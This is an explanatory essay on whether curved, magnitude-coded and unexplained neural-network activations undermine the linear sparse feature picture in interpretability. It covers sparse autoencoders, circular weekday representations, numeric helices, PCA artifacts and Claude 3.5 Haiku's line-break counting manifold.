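# Do curved, magnitude-coded and unexplained activations show that linear sparse features are only an approximation?

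## The linear sparse feature picture and its separate claims

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by describing its internal parts and how they interact. At each step of its computation, the network holds a long list of numbers, called a vector. Much of this research starts from the idea that this vector is a sum of a few others, each representing one property of the input, such as being in French or being about the Golden Gate Bridge. This idea is usually called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

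Several findings fit the linear sparse feature picture badly. Some language models represent the days of the week on a circle, some networks store information in a vector's length instead of its direction, and tools based on the picture never fully reconstruct a network's internal state. Better tools and a few extra kinds of vector might account for these findings, or the findings might show that sums of vectors only approximate what the network computes with. The picture combines separate claims, and a finding may bear on only one of them.

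### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token position, each layer of the model computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called the activation for that layer and position. In GPT-2 Small, an early and much-studied OpenAI model, this vector has 768 entries. Almost all current language models are transformers, in which each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector instead of overwriting it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that nothing in the residual stream gives its individual entries a special role. A property can therefore lie along any direction in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional space and doesn't need its own entry.

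*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers mean by "feature": a single neuron, a direction, an entry in a learned dictionary, or a component of a circuit (a subnetwork that produces some behaviour). It is clearer to use the word for a property or variable of the input, and to leave open how the network represents it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) do roughly this in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to some of the possible inputs, and say the feature is active on those inputs. For example, a function that assigns each integer token its value is a one-dimensional feature.

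The function that computes a feature's value from the input need not be simple. Recognising French, for example, takes a lot of non-linear computation. The "linear" in the hypothesis describes only the step from the feature's value to the activation vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the Anthropic paper that popularised the hypothesis, makes this point explicitly.

A tiny example shows what that step looks like. Take a space with only two dimensions. Let the direction $\mathbf{d}_1 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ stand for "the text is in French" and $\mathbf{d}_2 = (-0.8,\ 0.6)$ for "the text is a question". Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. For an input with intensity 3 on the first property and 2 on the second, the activation is

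$$\mathbf{x} = 3\,(0.6,\ 0.8) + 2\,(-0.8,\ 0.6) = (0.2,\ 3.6).$$

Neither 0.2 nor 3.6 means anything by itself, but dot products (multiply entry by entry, then add up) recover both intensities. The dot product of $\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{d}_1$ is $0.12 + 2.88 = 3$, and with $\mathbf{d}_2$ it is $-0.16 + 2.16 = 2$. For a property that comes in degrees, the intensity can be the degree. For entities and yes-or-no properties, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets the intensity as roughly how much the input supports them or makes them prominent.

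A linear probe is this dot product with a fitted vector. A researcher collects activations for inputs with known labels and looks for the vector whose dot product with the activations best predicts the labels. The result depends heavily on the choice of labels. Lee and colleagues recount that Nanda and colleagues studied a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black piece" versus "white piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy, which made the board state look non-linear, but probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" on the same model reached 99%.

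Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Researchers usually see shapes such as circles by plotting the activations along two or three of these directions.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model seems to need to represent far more properties than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use directions that are only nearly at right angles, and a high-dimensional space can hold a huge number of these. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. If we add a third direction, $\mathbf{d}_3 = (1,\ 0)$, to the example for a property that the input lacks, the dot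 product of $\mathbf{d}_3$ with $\mathbf{x}$ is 0.2 when it should be 0.

PCA can't recover directions packed in this way, since it never returns more of them than the space has dimensions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with a learned dictionary of directions, or atoms, which researchers train to rebuild each activation from a handful of them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the goal as

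$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed offset, each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is an atom of length 1 and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ says how active the atom is on this input. The encoder computes the activities and the decoder adds up the atoms:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}) + \mathbf{c}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}.$$

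ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $\mathbf{c}$ is a second offset that works as a set of thresholds, and the columns of $W_d$ are the atoms. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x}).$$

The left-hand term penalizes bad reconstruction and the right-hand term penalizes activity, with $\lambda$ setting the tradeoff between them. Engels and colleagues write the penalty as a count of the active atoms, which is closer to what researchers want. But a count changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training, so in practice researchers use a smoother penalty. The average count, known as L0, is still a standard measure of how sparse an SAE is.

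Suppose the dictionary in the two-dimensional example holds all three directions, and the encoder takes dot products with them and applies a threshold of 0.5 to the third. The dot products are 3, 2 and 0.2, and the threshold turns the last one into 0, so the decoder returns $3\mathbf{d}_1 + 2\mathbf{d}_2$, which is exactly $\mathbf{x} = (0.2,\ 3.6)$. The loss is therefore just the sparsity penalty, $5\lambda$. But $6\mathbf{d}_2 + 5\mathbf{d}_3$ also equals $\mathbf{x}$ and also uses two atoms. Only the size of the penalty, $5\lambda$ against $11\lambda$, favours the original decomposition. Once a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, the activation alone doesn't determine which atoms produced it, and choosing them requires an assumption about sparsity.

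On real networks $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ never matches $\mathbf{x}$ exactly, and the difference is the remainder, or reconstruction error. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations from a 512-neuron layer of a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. They found that a typical atom was interpretable, meaning that a person could say what sort of text activated it. Single neurons were often not interpretable in this sense. For example, one neuron in the same model responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

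### Four claims

People who invoke the linear representation hypothesis don't all mean the same thing. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) finds several formulations in use, among them that a relation is a displacement (the step from "king" to "queen"), that a linear probe can decode a property, and that features sit in superposition. For judging curved, magnitude-coded and unexplained activations, the useful division is into these four claims:

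1. One-dimensionality: each feature is a single number, stored along a single direction.
2. Linearity: features combine by addition, and a more intense feature is the same vector scaled up.
3. Sparsity: only a few of the many features are active on any one input.
4. Completeness: such features account for everything that the network represents and computes.

One-dimensionality and linearity have caused the most confusion. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls a representation linear if "features correspond to directions in activation space", and then writes the activation as a sum of those directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. That definition includes both claims, so when Engels and colleagues reported circular features in language models, it was unclear whether they had refuted the whole hypothesis or only part of it. Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind *Toy Models*, responded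 in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024). He conceded that the old definition had combined two different claims, and proposed using "linear" only for the mathematical property.

Olah's version has two conditions. The first is composition as addition, which means that the network represents two features together by adding their vectors. The second is intensity as scaling, which means that making a feature stronger multiplies its vector by a larger number and changes nothing else. Neither condition requires a feature to be one-dimensional. Suppose a model represents the day of the week as a point on a circle. Scaling the point for Tuesday moves it along a ray from the origin, which changes the intensity but not the meaning. Wednesday lies on a different ray. When the day of the week doesn't matter, the whole circle shrinks to a point. This feature needs two dimensions but is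 still linear in Olah's sense.

Olah thinks linearity is a much deeper claim than one-dimensionality. If multidimensional features exist, most interpretability work can adapt with little change. If linearity fails, he writes, "it's back to the drawing board", because researchers would have to reconsider even how to think about a network's weights. He also argues that the existing evidence from probes and from steering (adding a vector to an activation to change the output) was always evidence for linearity, since each such experiment fixes one meaning in advance and so follows a single ray. That seems right, but it also means that a successful probe for "Tuesday" doesn't show whether Tuesday has a direction of its own or is one point on a circle. Olah was "not at all confident" that his definitions would last. He considered also requiring that a linear function can roughly read off a feature's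 intensity, but left this undecided.

Engels and colleagues accepted the distinction and describe their circles as linear features that are not one-dimensional. Their hypothesis differs little from the older one, which writes an activation as $\sum_i \mathbf{v}_i f_i$, with a vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ and a single number $f_i$ for each feature. They write it as $\sum_i \mathbf{V}_i \mathbf{f}_i$, where $\mathbf{f}_i$ is a short list of numbers and the matrix $\mathbf{V}_i$ maps that list into a small subspace. The features are still sparse and still add together. A circle alone is therefore evidence against one-dimensionality, but not against the other claims about individual features.

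Linearity would fail if doubling a vector did not give more of the same property. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes a possible case, in which a direction holds the value of a cosine. Doubling the vector there gives a different cosine value, or a number outside the cosine's range of −1 to 1.

Sparsity is independent of both. A network could add up thousands of active features at every token and be perfectly linear, but an SAE would then be unlikely to separate them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows how much sparsity matters by bounding the number of dimensions a layer needs to store $m$ features of which at most $k$ are active at once. If linear probes must be able to read every feature to within a fixed error, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough, and close to that many are necessary. The total number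 of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width of the layer, while doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples the width required. If features can be read non-linearly, about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough. A network could therefore store features as a sum of directions even though no set of linear probes could fully read them. *Toy Models* had treated linear storage and linear readability as going together, and Olah's undecided extra condition concerns the difference between them.

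Completeness differs from the other claims because it covers the whole network, so no number of supporting examples can establish it. The clearest discussion is *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), which Lewis Smith, then an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote in a personal capacity. His weak hypothesis is that some or many of the features a network uses are represented as atoms, meaning directions in activation space. The strong hypothesis is that all features, or the vast majority, are represented this way, so manipulating atoms is all the network does. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative, and he objects that research plans often rely on the strong version implicitly. For example, listing every feature of a model and checking each for danger makes little sense if the list leaves out much of what the model does.

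He separates out a further assumption, monosemanticity, which says that each atom has one meaning that a person can understand in isolation. This could fail even if the strong hypothesis were true. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which is a real variable even though it corresponds to nothing in the input or output. A network might hold similar variables, each with its own direction, and someone who studied only the texts that activate them would not understand them.

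Smith argues against the strong hypothesis by borrowing the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that a system can act on knowledge without storing it as a separate item. A chess program may always move its knights legally because of the way many small routines interact, even if the rule isn't stored anywhere in the program. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) raises a related doubt about structure. A sum of features is unordered, while most computer programs rely on far more intricate data structures. For example, a sum of features for "dog", "man" and "bites" doesn't specify who bit whom.

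These arguments show only that completeness could be false. A network might contain a counter like Smith's, but he doesn't report finding one. The weak hypothesis, by contrast, is almost impossible to refute. As Lee and colleagues complain, its defender can say that any counterexample wasn't one of the "some" features. They want every claim of linearity to name the model, layer, feature and data. They also count circular features as counterexamples to Smith's strong version, which is correct given that he worded it with one direction per feature. But Smith notes that a broader notion of "atom", along Olah's lines, would leave most of his arguments unchanged. Someone could include circles in the dictionary and still assert completeness.

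### The network's own variables, or a description of them

All of this leaves open what a feature is. Bricken and colleagues asked early on whether features are what a model is really built from or "just a convenient post-hoc description" of it. They did not take a side, though they thought it telling that similar features turned up in separately trained models.

On a realist reading, the features are the variables the network itself uses. If a model has a day-of-the-week feature and is working out what comes two days after Monday, some later layer uses that feature in its computation. On an approximation reading, a sparse sum of directions is a simplified description, somewhat like a physicist's frictionless plane. It predicts and steers the network well enough for certain purposes, but the actual computation may use something else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes this second view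 and calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Either reading is compatible with accepting some of the four claims and rejecting others. For example, a realist can give up the claim that features are one-dimensional and still hold that the network uses the whole circle of days as a variable.

Realism requires more than a successful probe. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it. A probe shows that information about the day has reached a layer, but only an intervention can show that later layers use it. The experimenter changes the activation so that the feature takes another value, then checks whether the output changes to match. This requirement fits the philosophical notion of a representation in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025): an internal component whose function is to carry information about something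 outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour.

More than one dictionary may pass an intervention test. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity and concludes that, as mechanisms, they are underdetermined. In Smith's example, a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, using six variables, but an SAE with spare atoms may assign one to each of the nine combinations (red circle, blue square and so on). Those nine features could reconstruct the activations just as well, and a person would find each one easy to interpret. Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE to more powerful dictionary methods partly because of a related concern, that a powerful method might extract features that the model, with its more limited machinery, cannot access.

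If the realist reading is right and there is a true set of features, a wide enough and well enough tuned SAE should converge on it. Smith made this prediction explicit in a reply to a reader of his essay, and added that he knew of no evidence for such convergence, even in toy models.

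## Circular representations of days, months and numbers

The best-tested candidates for features that need more than one direction are the days of the week and the months of the year. They repeat, and a circle makes arithmetic on repeating things easy. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6. On a straight line, two days from Saturday is 5 + 2 = 7, which is off the end, so something has to notice the overshoot and subtract 7. On a circle, day $k$ sits at the angle $2\pi k/7$, or $k$ sevenths of a full turn:

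$$\mathrm{circle}(k) = \big(\cos(2\pi k/7),\ \sin(2\pi k/7)\big).$$

Adding days is now a rotation. Saturday is at five sevenths of a turn, which is the point $(-0.223,\ -0.975)$. Two days is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn, an angle with cosine −0.223 and sine 0.975. The school formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum of angles give

$$(-0.223)(-0.223) - (-0.975)(0.975) \approx 1, \qquad (-0.975)(-0.223) + (-0.223)(0.975) = 0.$$

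The result is $(1, 0)$, which is Monday. The overshoot needs no correction, because seven sevenths of a turn leads back to the start.

These formulas multiply the coordinates of the day by the coordinates of the duration. A weighted sum can't do that, so a network that worked this way would need its non-linear parts. Engels and colleagues recount that researchers who analyzed small transformers trained only on modular addition found circles in them, along with two different algorithms for using the circles, nicknamed the "clock" and the "pizza". That finding doesn't establish whether a language model trained on ordinary text does anything similar.

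### Moving a point on the circle

Engels and colleagues found circles of weekdays and months, in calendar order, by searching SAE dictionaries for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. To test whether models use such circles, they wrote prompts like "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Combining seven starting days with durations of one to seven days gave 49 prompts, and the same scheme for months gave 144. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month got a higher logit (the score a model gives to each possible next token) than the other days or months.

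Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday prompts and 125 of the 144 month prompts correctly. Llama 3 8B, a similar model from Meta, answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10 correctly, close to the 7 or so and 12 or so expected from guessing. Since GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic, finding a circle in a model's activations doesn't show that the model calculates with it. GPT-2 may well use its circles for something else.

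The two larger models also failed at bare prompts such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)", so whatever they learned is tied to the calendar. On the weekday prompts, 13 of Mistral's 18 wrong answers were exactly one day too early, as one would expect from a rotation (or a step along a line) that falls slightly short. Of Llama's 20 wrong answers, 18 were "Tuesday" or "Thursday", whatever the question, which looks more like a default guess than imprecise arithmetic.

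The main experiment changes the circle and watches the answer. For weekdays it goes like this:

1. Record the activations at the token for the starting day, in one layer, across all 49 prompts. Use PCA to keep only the five directions along which they vary most.
2. Fit a linear probe that turns those five numbers into two, with $\mathrm{circle}(k)$ as the target for day $k$.
3. Take a prompt, such as "two days from Monday", and pick another starting day, such as Thursday. Replace the activation with one that has Thursday's point on the circle and, in every other respect, the average over all the prompts.
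4. Run the remaining layers and compare the logits of the old answer (Wednesday) and the new one (Saturday).

In symbols, with $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ for the average activation, $W$ for the five principal directions, $P$ for the probe and $P^{+}$ for its pseudoinverse (which turns a point on the circle back into the five numbers), the new activation is

$$\mathbf{x}^{*} = \bar{\mathbf{x}} + W^{\top}P^{+}\big(\mathrm{circle}(k') - PW\bar{\mathbf{x}}\big).$$

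The formula uses only the label $k'$ of the new day, so it computes Thursday's point with a cosine and a sine, without using activations recorded while the model reads "Thursday".

Engels and colleagues made six such replacements for each weekday prompt and eleven for each month prompt, for totals of 294 and 1,584. In the early layers, moving the point on the circle had almost the same effect as patching the whole layer, which means replacing the entire activation with one from a real prompt about the new day. It also usually worked better than swapping the five principal components. That comparison is a little unfair because the swap left any traces of the original day in the rest of the activation, while the circle intervention averaged them away. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, by which point the model has copied the day to the final token of the prompt.

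This is good evidence that the two coordinates are enough for later layers to identify the day, but not that the model relies only on them. Engels and colleagues averaged out the rest of the activation because it might hold a backup copy of the day.

Fitting a probe to so few points is also a problem. If seven activations were all equally far from one another, with no calendar order, some flat projection of them would still be a regular heptagon with the days in calendar order, and other projections would show them in every other order. A probe that searches five dimensions for a circle therefore has a fair chance of finding one, and moving a point along it might still change the answer.

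A second version of the experiment avoids most of this problem. Engels and colleagues had already found a plane for the weekdays by searching the layer-8 SAE dictionary for Mistral. They picked it out by eye, but the SAE was trained without day labels. When they projected the activations from the weekday prompts into that plane, the points formed a circle. They then fitted the circular probe inside the plane. A linear map from one plane to another can stretch or turn a ring of points but can't rearrange their order, so the calendar order must already have been in the plane.

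They measured success as the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, so more negative is better. At layer 8, the SAE plane averaged −2.01, against −2.58 for the probe fitted to the principal components. When they applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the principal-component probe stopped working, at 0.029, while the SAE plane reached −2.32. They take this as a hint that the SAE found a truer feature, or at least a more robust one. A more mundane explanation is that the SAE was trained on over a billion tokens of varied text and the probe on 49 nearly identical prompts, so the probe could have fitted quirks of one layer. Either way, the circle in the SAE plane isn't an artifact of fitting a probe.

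Engels and colleagues also tested positions that don't correspond to any real day. They tried 21 radii, from zero to twice the circle's normal size, at 100 angles each, and recorded Mistral's top answer for every position. They concluded that the angle determines which day Mistral answers. This result is harder to explain away than that of the basic intervention, because a model that only recognised seven familiar vectors would not be expected to respond to the angle of an unfamiliar one.

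The answer also seems to be represented on a circle. At the final token, no circle is visible in the top principal components. But after Engels and colleagues subtracted what the starting day and the duration could each explain separately, the remaining part of Mistral's layer-25 activations formed a very clear circle, ordered by the correct answer. They also found that MLP layers, which process each token position separately, compute the answer, while attention, which moves information between positions, only brings the day and duration together. The input and the answer therefore both seem to lie on circles, but none of these experiments shows that the model gets from one to the other by rotation.

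### Numbers on a helix

Circles could be useful even for ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap around, because the last digit of a written number repeats every ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) add two numbers between 0 and 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums right.

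They first looked at GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360 after its first layer. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, showed strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For the numbers below 100, the first principal component was also roughly a straight line. They therefore modelled the activation for a number $a$ as a fixed matrix $C$ times nine simple functions of $a$:

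$$\mathbf{x}(a) = C\,\big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100\big]^{\top}.$$

A line plus one circle is a helix, like a coiled spring, and a line plus four circles is called a generalized helix. A model could use this shape to add 37 and 25. On the circle with period 10, 37 is at seven tenths of a turn and 25 is at five tenths. They add up to twelve tenths, which is the same position as two tenths, so the answer ends in 2. On the circle with period 100, they add up to 62 hundredths of a turn, so the answer is around 60. The position on this larger circle needs to be right only to within about five, because the smaller circle gives the last digit.

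This would explain why a model uses circles when it also has a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line almost perfectly to GPT-J's representations of numbers ($R^2 = 0.997$). But when they added numbers by adding positions on that line, fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 landed nearest to the right answer, while GPT-J got over 80% right. GPT-J's errors also fit the circles. When it gave a wrong number, it was off by exactly 10 in over 70% of cases, so the last digit was still correct.

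To test whether the model uses the helix, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the helix formula's value for the right one, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. They compared this with patching in the real activation, its first nine principal components, or a ninth-degree polynomial in $a$, and repeated the test on other tasks. These are the rises at the best layer for each method:

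| Task | Real activation | Nine principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| $a$ modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, nine computed numbers recover about 86% of the effect of the real 4,096-entry activation. They do better than the nine principal components, even though those are taken from the real activation. Deleting the helix's dimensions damaged addition about as much as deleting the whole activation. This goes further than the weekday experiment by suggesting that the helix is necessary for addition as well as nearly sufficient. But on the last three tasks the helix does worse than the principal components,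 and for division it does no better than a polynomial. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the model's representations of numbers probably have structure that the helix doesn't capture.

They then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a + b$, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. At some layers the nine-parameter helix for $a + b$ fits the last token's activations better than 27 principal components do. They suspect the model uses the angle-sum formulas, but they couldn't find the multiplication of cosines and sines that those formulas require. The "pizza" networks also show that a model can add on circles in other ways. The helix for $a + b$ mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, so Llama may well use other methods too.

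*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a later study of the same model, confirms that Llama 3.1 8B represents months and weekdays on circles at the input, but reports that the model doesn't add on those circles. For "six months after August", it uses the same base-10 addition and periodic number features as for plain sums, in effect adding 8 and 6 to get 14. It converts the total back to a circle of months only in late layers, where 14 becomes February.

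This is compatible with everything Engels and colleagues observed when they moved the point. If a layer reads August from the circle and converts it to an 8, changing the circle will change the 8. But they described the circles as "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks, which now looks too strong for Llama 3.1 8B. That model reads the month from the circle and writes the answer to a circle, but it uses the number features for the addition. Engels and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Mistral, which may work differently.

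### Could PCA have produced the circles?

Statisticians have known for decades that plots of principal components easily produce curves. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) plotted the 2005 voting records of 401 members of the US House of Representatives using multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that preserves the distances between points as closely as possible. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party. Applying PCA directly to the votes produced much the same plot.

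Diaconis and colleagues explain the horseshoe-shaped curves with a model in which every member has a position on a straight line from left to right. Each bill cuts the line at some point, and the members on either side of the cut vote differently. Each step from left to right flips a few votes that no earlier step flipped, so the corresponding path through the space of all 669 votes keeps turning into new dimensions. PCA only projects and can't bend a straight path, so the curve comes from the path itself. The best one-dimensional summary of the path is half a cosine wave, and the next best is a full wave. Plotting one against the other gives an arch, although the only variable behind the data is a position on a line.

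*Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on work by Maxwell Shinn, describes a similar trap in neuroscience. Shinn showed that when signals are merely smooth in time or space, PCA returns oscillations that aren't in the signals, which he called phantom oscillations.

The same mathematics applies to the days of the week. Suppose the similarity between a model's activations for two days depends only on how far apart the days are, counting Sunday as next to Monday, and falls as that distance grows. Then the top two principal components of the seven activations must be a cosine and a sine, so the plot must be a circle. The circle reflects a real pattern in the similarities, but the plot shows little beyond that pattern, which could arise because people use neighbouring days in similar sentences.

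The plots of years are weaker evidence still. Engels and colleagues also found the years of the twentieth century arranged in a circle in GPT-2, but 1999 doesn't lead back to 1900. An ordered sequence that doesn't wrap around is the kind that produces horseshoes, and they intervened only on days and months.

For numbers, the objection applies only to the part of the helix with period 100. Smoothness produces slow waves, so it could explain this one, which completes a single cycle from 0 to 99, but not the waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark were themselves wary of slow waves and included this one partly because people count in tens. They also fitted a period-100 helix without the numbers ending in 3 and found that 93, for example, landed correctly between 89 and 95. They take this as evidence of a true curved manifold, but any smooth arch would pass the same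 test.

The interventions are better evidence against the objection than any plot. An arch that was only a by-product of similarity wouldn't have to affect later layers, but the weekday circle does, even when its coordinates come from a formula. For numbers, the polynomial in the table is smooth and has as many terms as the helix but doesn't repeat, and it recovers less than half as much of the effect on addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark also shuffled the numbers before fitting the helix, and the shuffled version had no causal effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just any set of points. When they fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in the other 20%, it still outperformed the principal components.

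### Which claim a circle contradicts

Olah and Engels et al. agree that if the weekday circle is a single feature, it contradicts one-dimensionality but not linearity. The circle's radius behaves somewhat as Olah's definition requires. In GPT-2, the main component of the weekday activations is an overall intensity that sets the size of the circle. The points therefore form something like a cone, where the angle represents the day and the distance from the tip represents the intensity.

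Counting the cosine and the sine as two separate features, each with its own direction, would preserve one-dimensionality but break linearity. Linearity fails for any direction that holds the value of a cosine. For example, doubling only the cosine coordinate of Tuesday's point moves it round towards Monday.

The whole number helix also fits inside a flat nine-dimensional subspace, because Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for it multiplies nine numbers by a fixed matrix. They still call the helix a non-linear manifold and count it as evidence against the strongest form of the linear representation hypothesis.

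## Curved representations of counts and where the curves come from

The circle of weekdays lies roughly in a plane, but other representations curve through several more dimensions. The one that researchers have traced in most detail comes from predicting line breaks. A model that predicts the next token has to do this because emails, source code and old court rulings often have a maximum line width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, does it.

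### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

To predict a line break, the model has to work out how long the current line is, how wide the document's lines are, and whether the next word fits in the remaining space. It has to do this from tokens it receives as identification numbers, which don't indicate how many characters each token contains. Gurnee and colleagues took ordinary prose, removed the line breaks and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

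Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations for each count of characters so far, from 1 to 150, and ran PCA on the 150 averages. They needed six components to capture 95% of the variance. Within those six dimensions the averages form one continuous curve, which looks like a helix in the first three components and twists in a more complicated way in the other three. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicts the count almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.985$) even though the count isn't stored along one direction, because a winding curve can still advance steadily along one direction.

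Researchers loosely call such a curve a manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) admit in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

One reason a model would use six dimensions for a single number is to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable. On a straight line, counts need a minimum gap between them to stand out from noise, so the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1. Transformers handle such differences in length badly, partly because they rescale activations between layers. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would solve the problem but use 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart and their vectors similar in length.

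The other reason is that the model has to compare two counts. Each head in an attention layer computes a score for every earlier token and draws information mainly from the tokens with the highest scores. The score is the dot product of two vectors, which learned matrices compute from the current token and the earlier one. In Haiku, the current token carries the character count and the previous newline token carries the line width, each on its own curve. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" whose matrices rotate one curve relative to the other.

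A plain circle shows why that helps. Suppose each character is worth 2 degrees, so a count of 45 sits at 90 degrees and a width of 50 at 100 degrees. If a head rotates all the counts forward by 10 degrees, the count of 45 lines up with the width of 50 and their dot product reaches its maximum of 1. The same rotation lines up 75 with 80, so the head detects "five characters left" at any line width. If the counts and widths lay on a straight line, the matrices could only stretch and shift the two numbers, and the score would essentially be their product. A count of 40 in a line of 60 would then score the same as a count of 20 in a line of 120.

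A single slow circle barely distinguishes nearby counts, though. At a count of 42, three characters before the peak, the score is still $\cos 6° \approx 0.995$. With a circle that turns ten times as fast, the score would fall to $\cos 60° = 0.5$ at the same count, but it would also return to 1 every 18 characters. Adding the scores from circles that turn at several different speeds gives a sharp peak with smaller bumps on either side.

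Haiku's counts have such bumps. The similarity between two count vectors drops below zero as the counts move apart, then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues call this "ringing", and it goes together with the ripples in the curve. Sines and cosines describe the curve almost as well as PCA does, explaining at most 10% less of the variance with the same number of components. Gurnee and colleagues also ran a simulation without any language. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each one attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve.

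A single boundary head produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so its output can't distinguish them. Haiku has several such heads with different offsets, and their outputs add up to a curve in two dimensions that separates all the values. After finding one of these heads, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there had to be others. The original count curve is also a sum of head outputs. In the first layer, the output of each important head lies almost along a straight ray, and adding these outputs produces the curve.

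The model's late layers represent the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. When the two vectors are added, a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real data, this boundary reached an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Three kinds of intervention support the account:

- Deleting the subspace that holds the count made Haiku's predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline.
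- In one example, the line had reached 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", no longer fitted. Replacing the average vector for 42 with the average for another count, within the six dimensions only, was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.
- Some counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in git diffs (records of changes to code). Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt distracted these heads and disrupted the newline prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few very disruptive ones mostly looked like code or delimiters.

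The first two interventions would also succeed if later layers merely recognised 150 separate vectors. But Gurnee and colleagues looked at the weights, which makes this study stronger than most. A boundary head's matrices align the two curves at a fixed offset, while those of a random head in the same layer don't.

They did not establish how Haiku determines the line width after seeing several lines of different lengths, or how it handles words longer than one token. Haiku's weights aren't public, so outsiders can't check the result directly. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeats part of the work on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compares several open models and finds that size alone doesn't determine how well they predict newlines.

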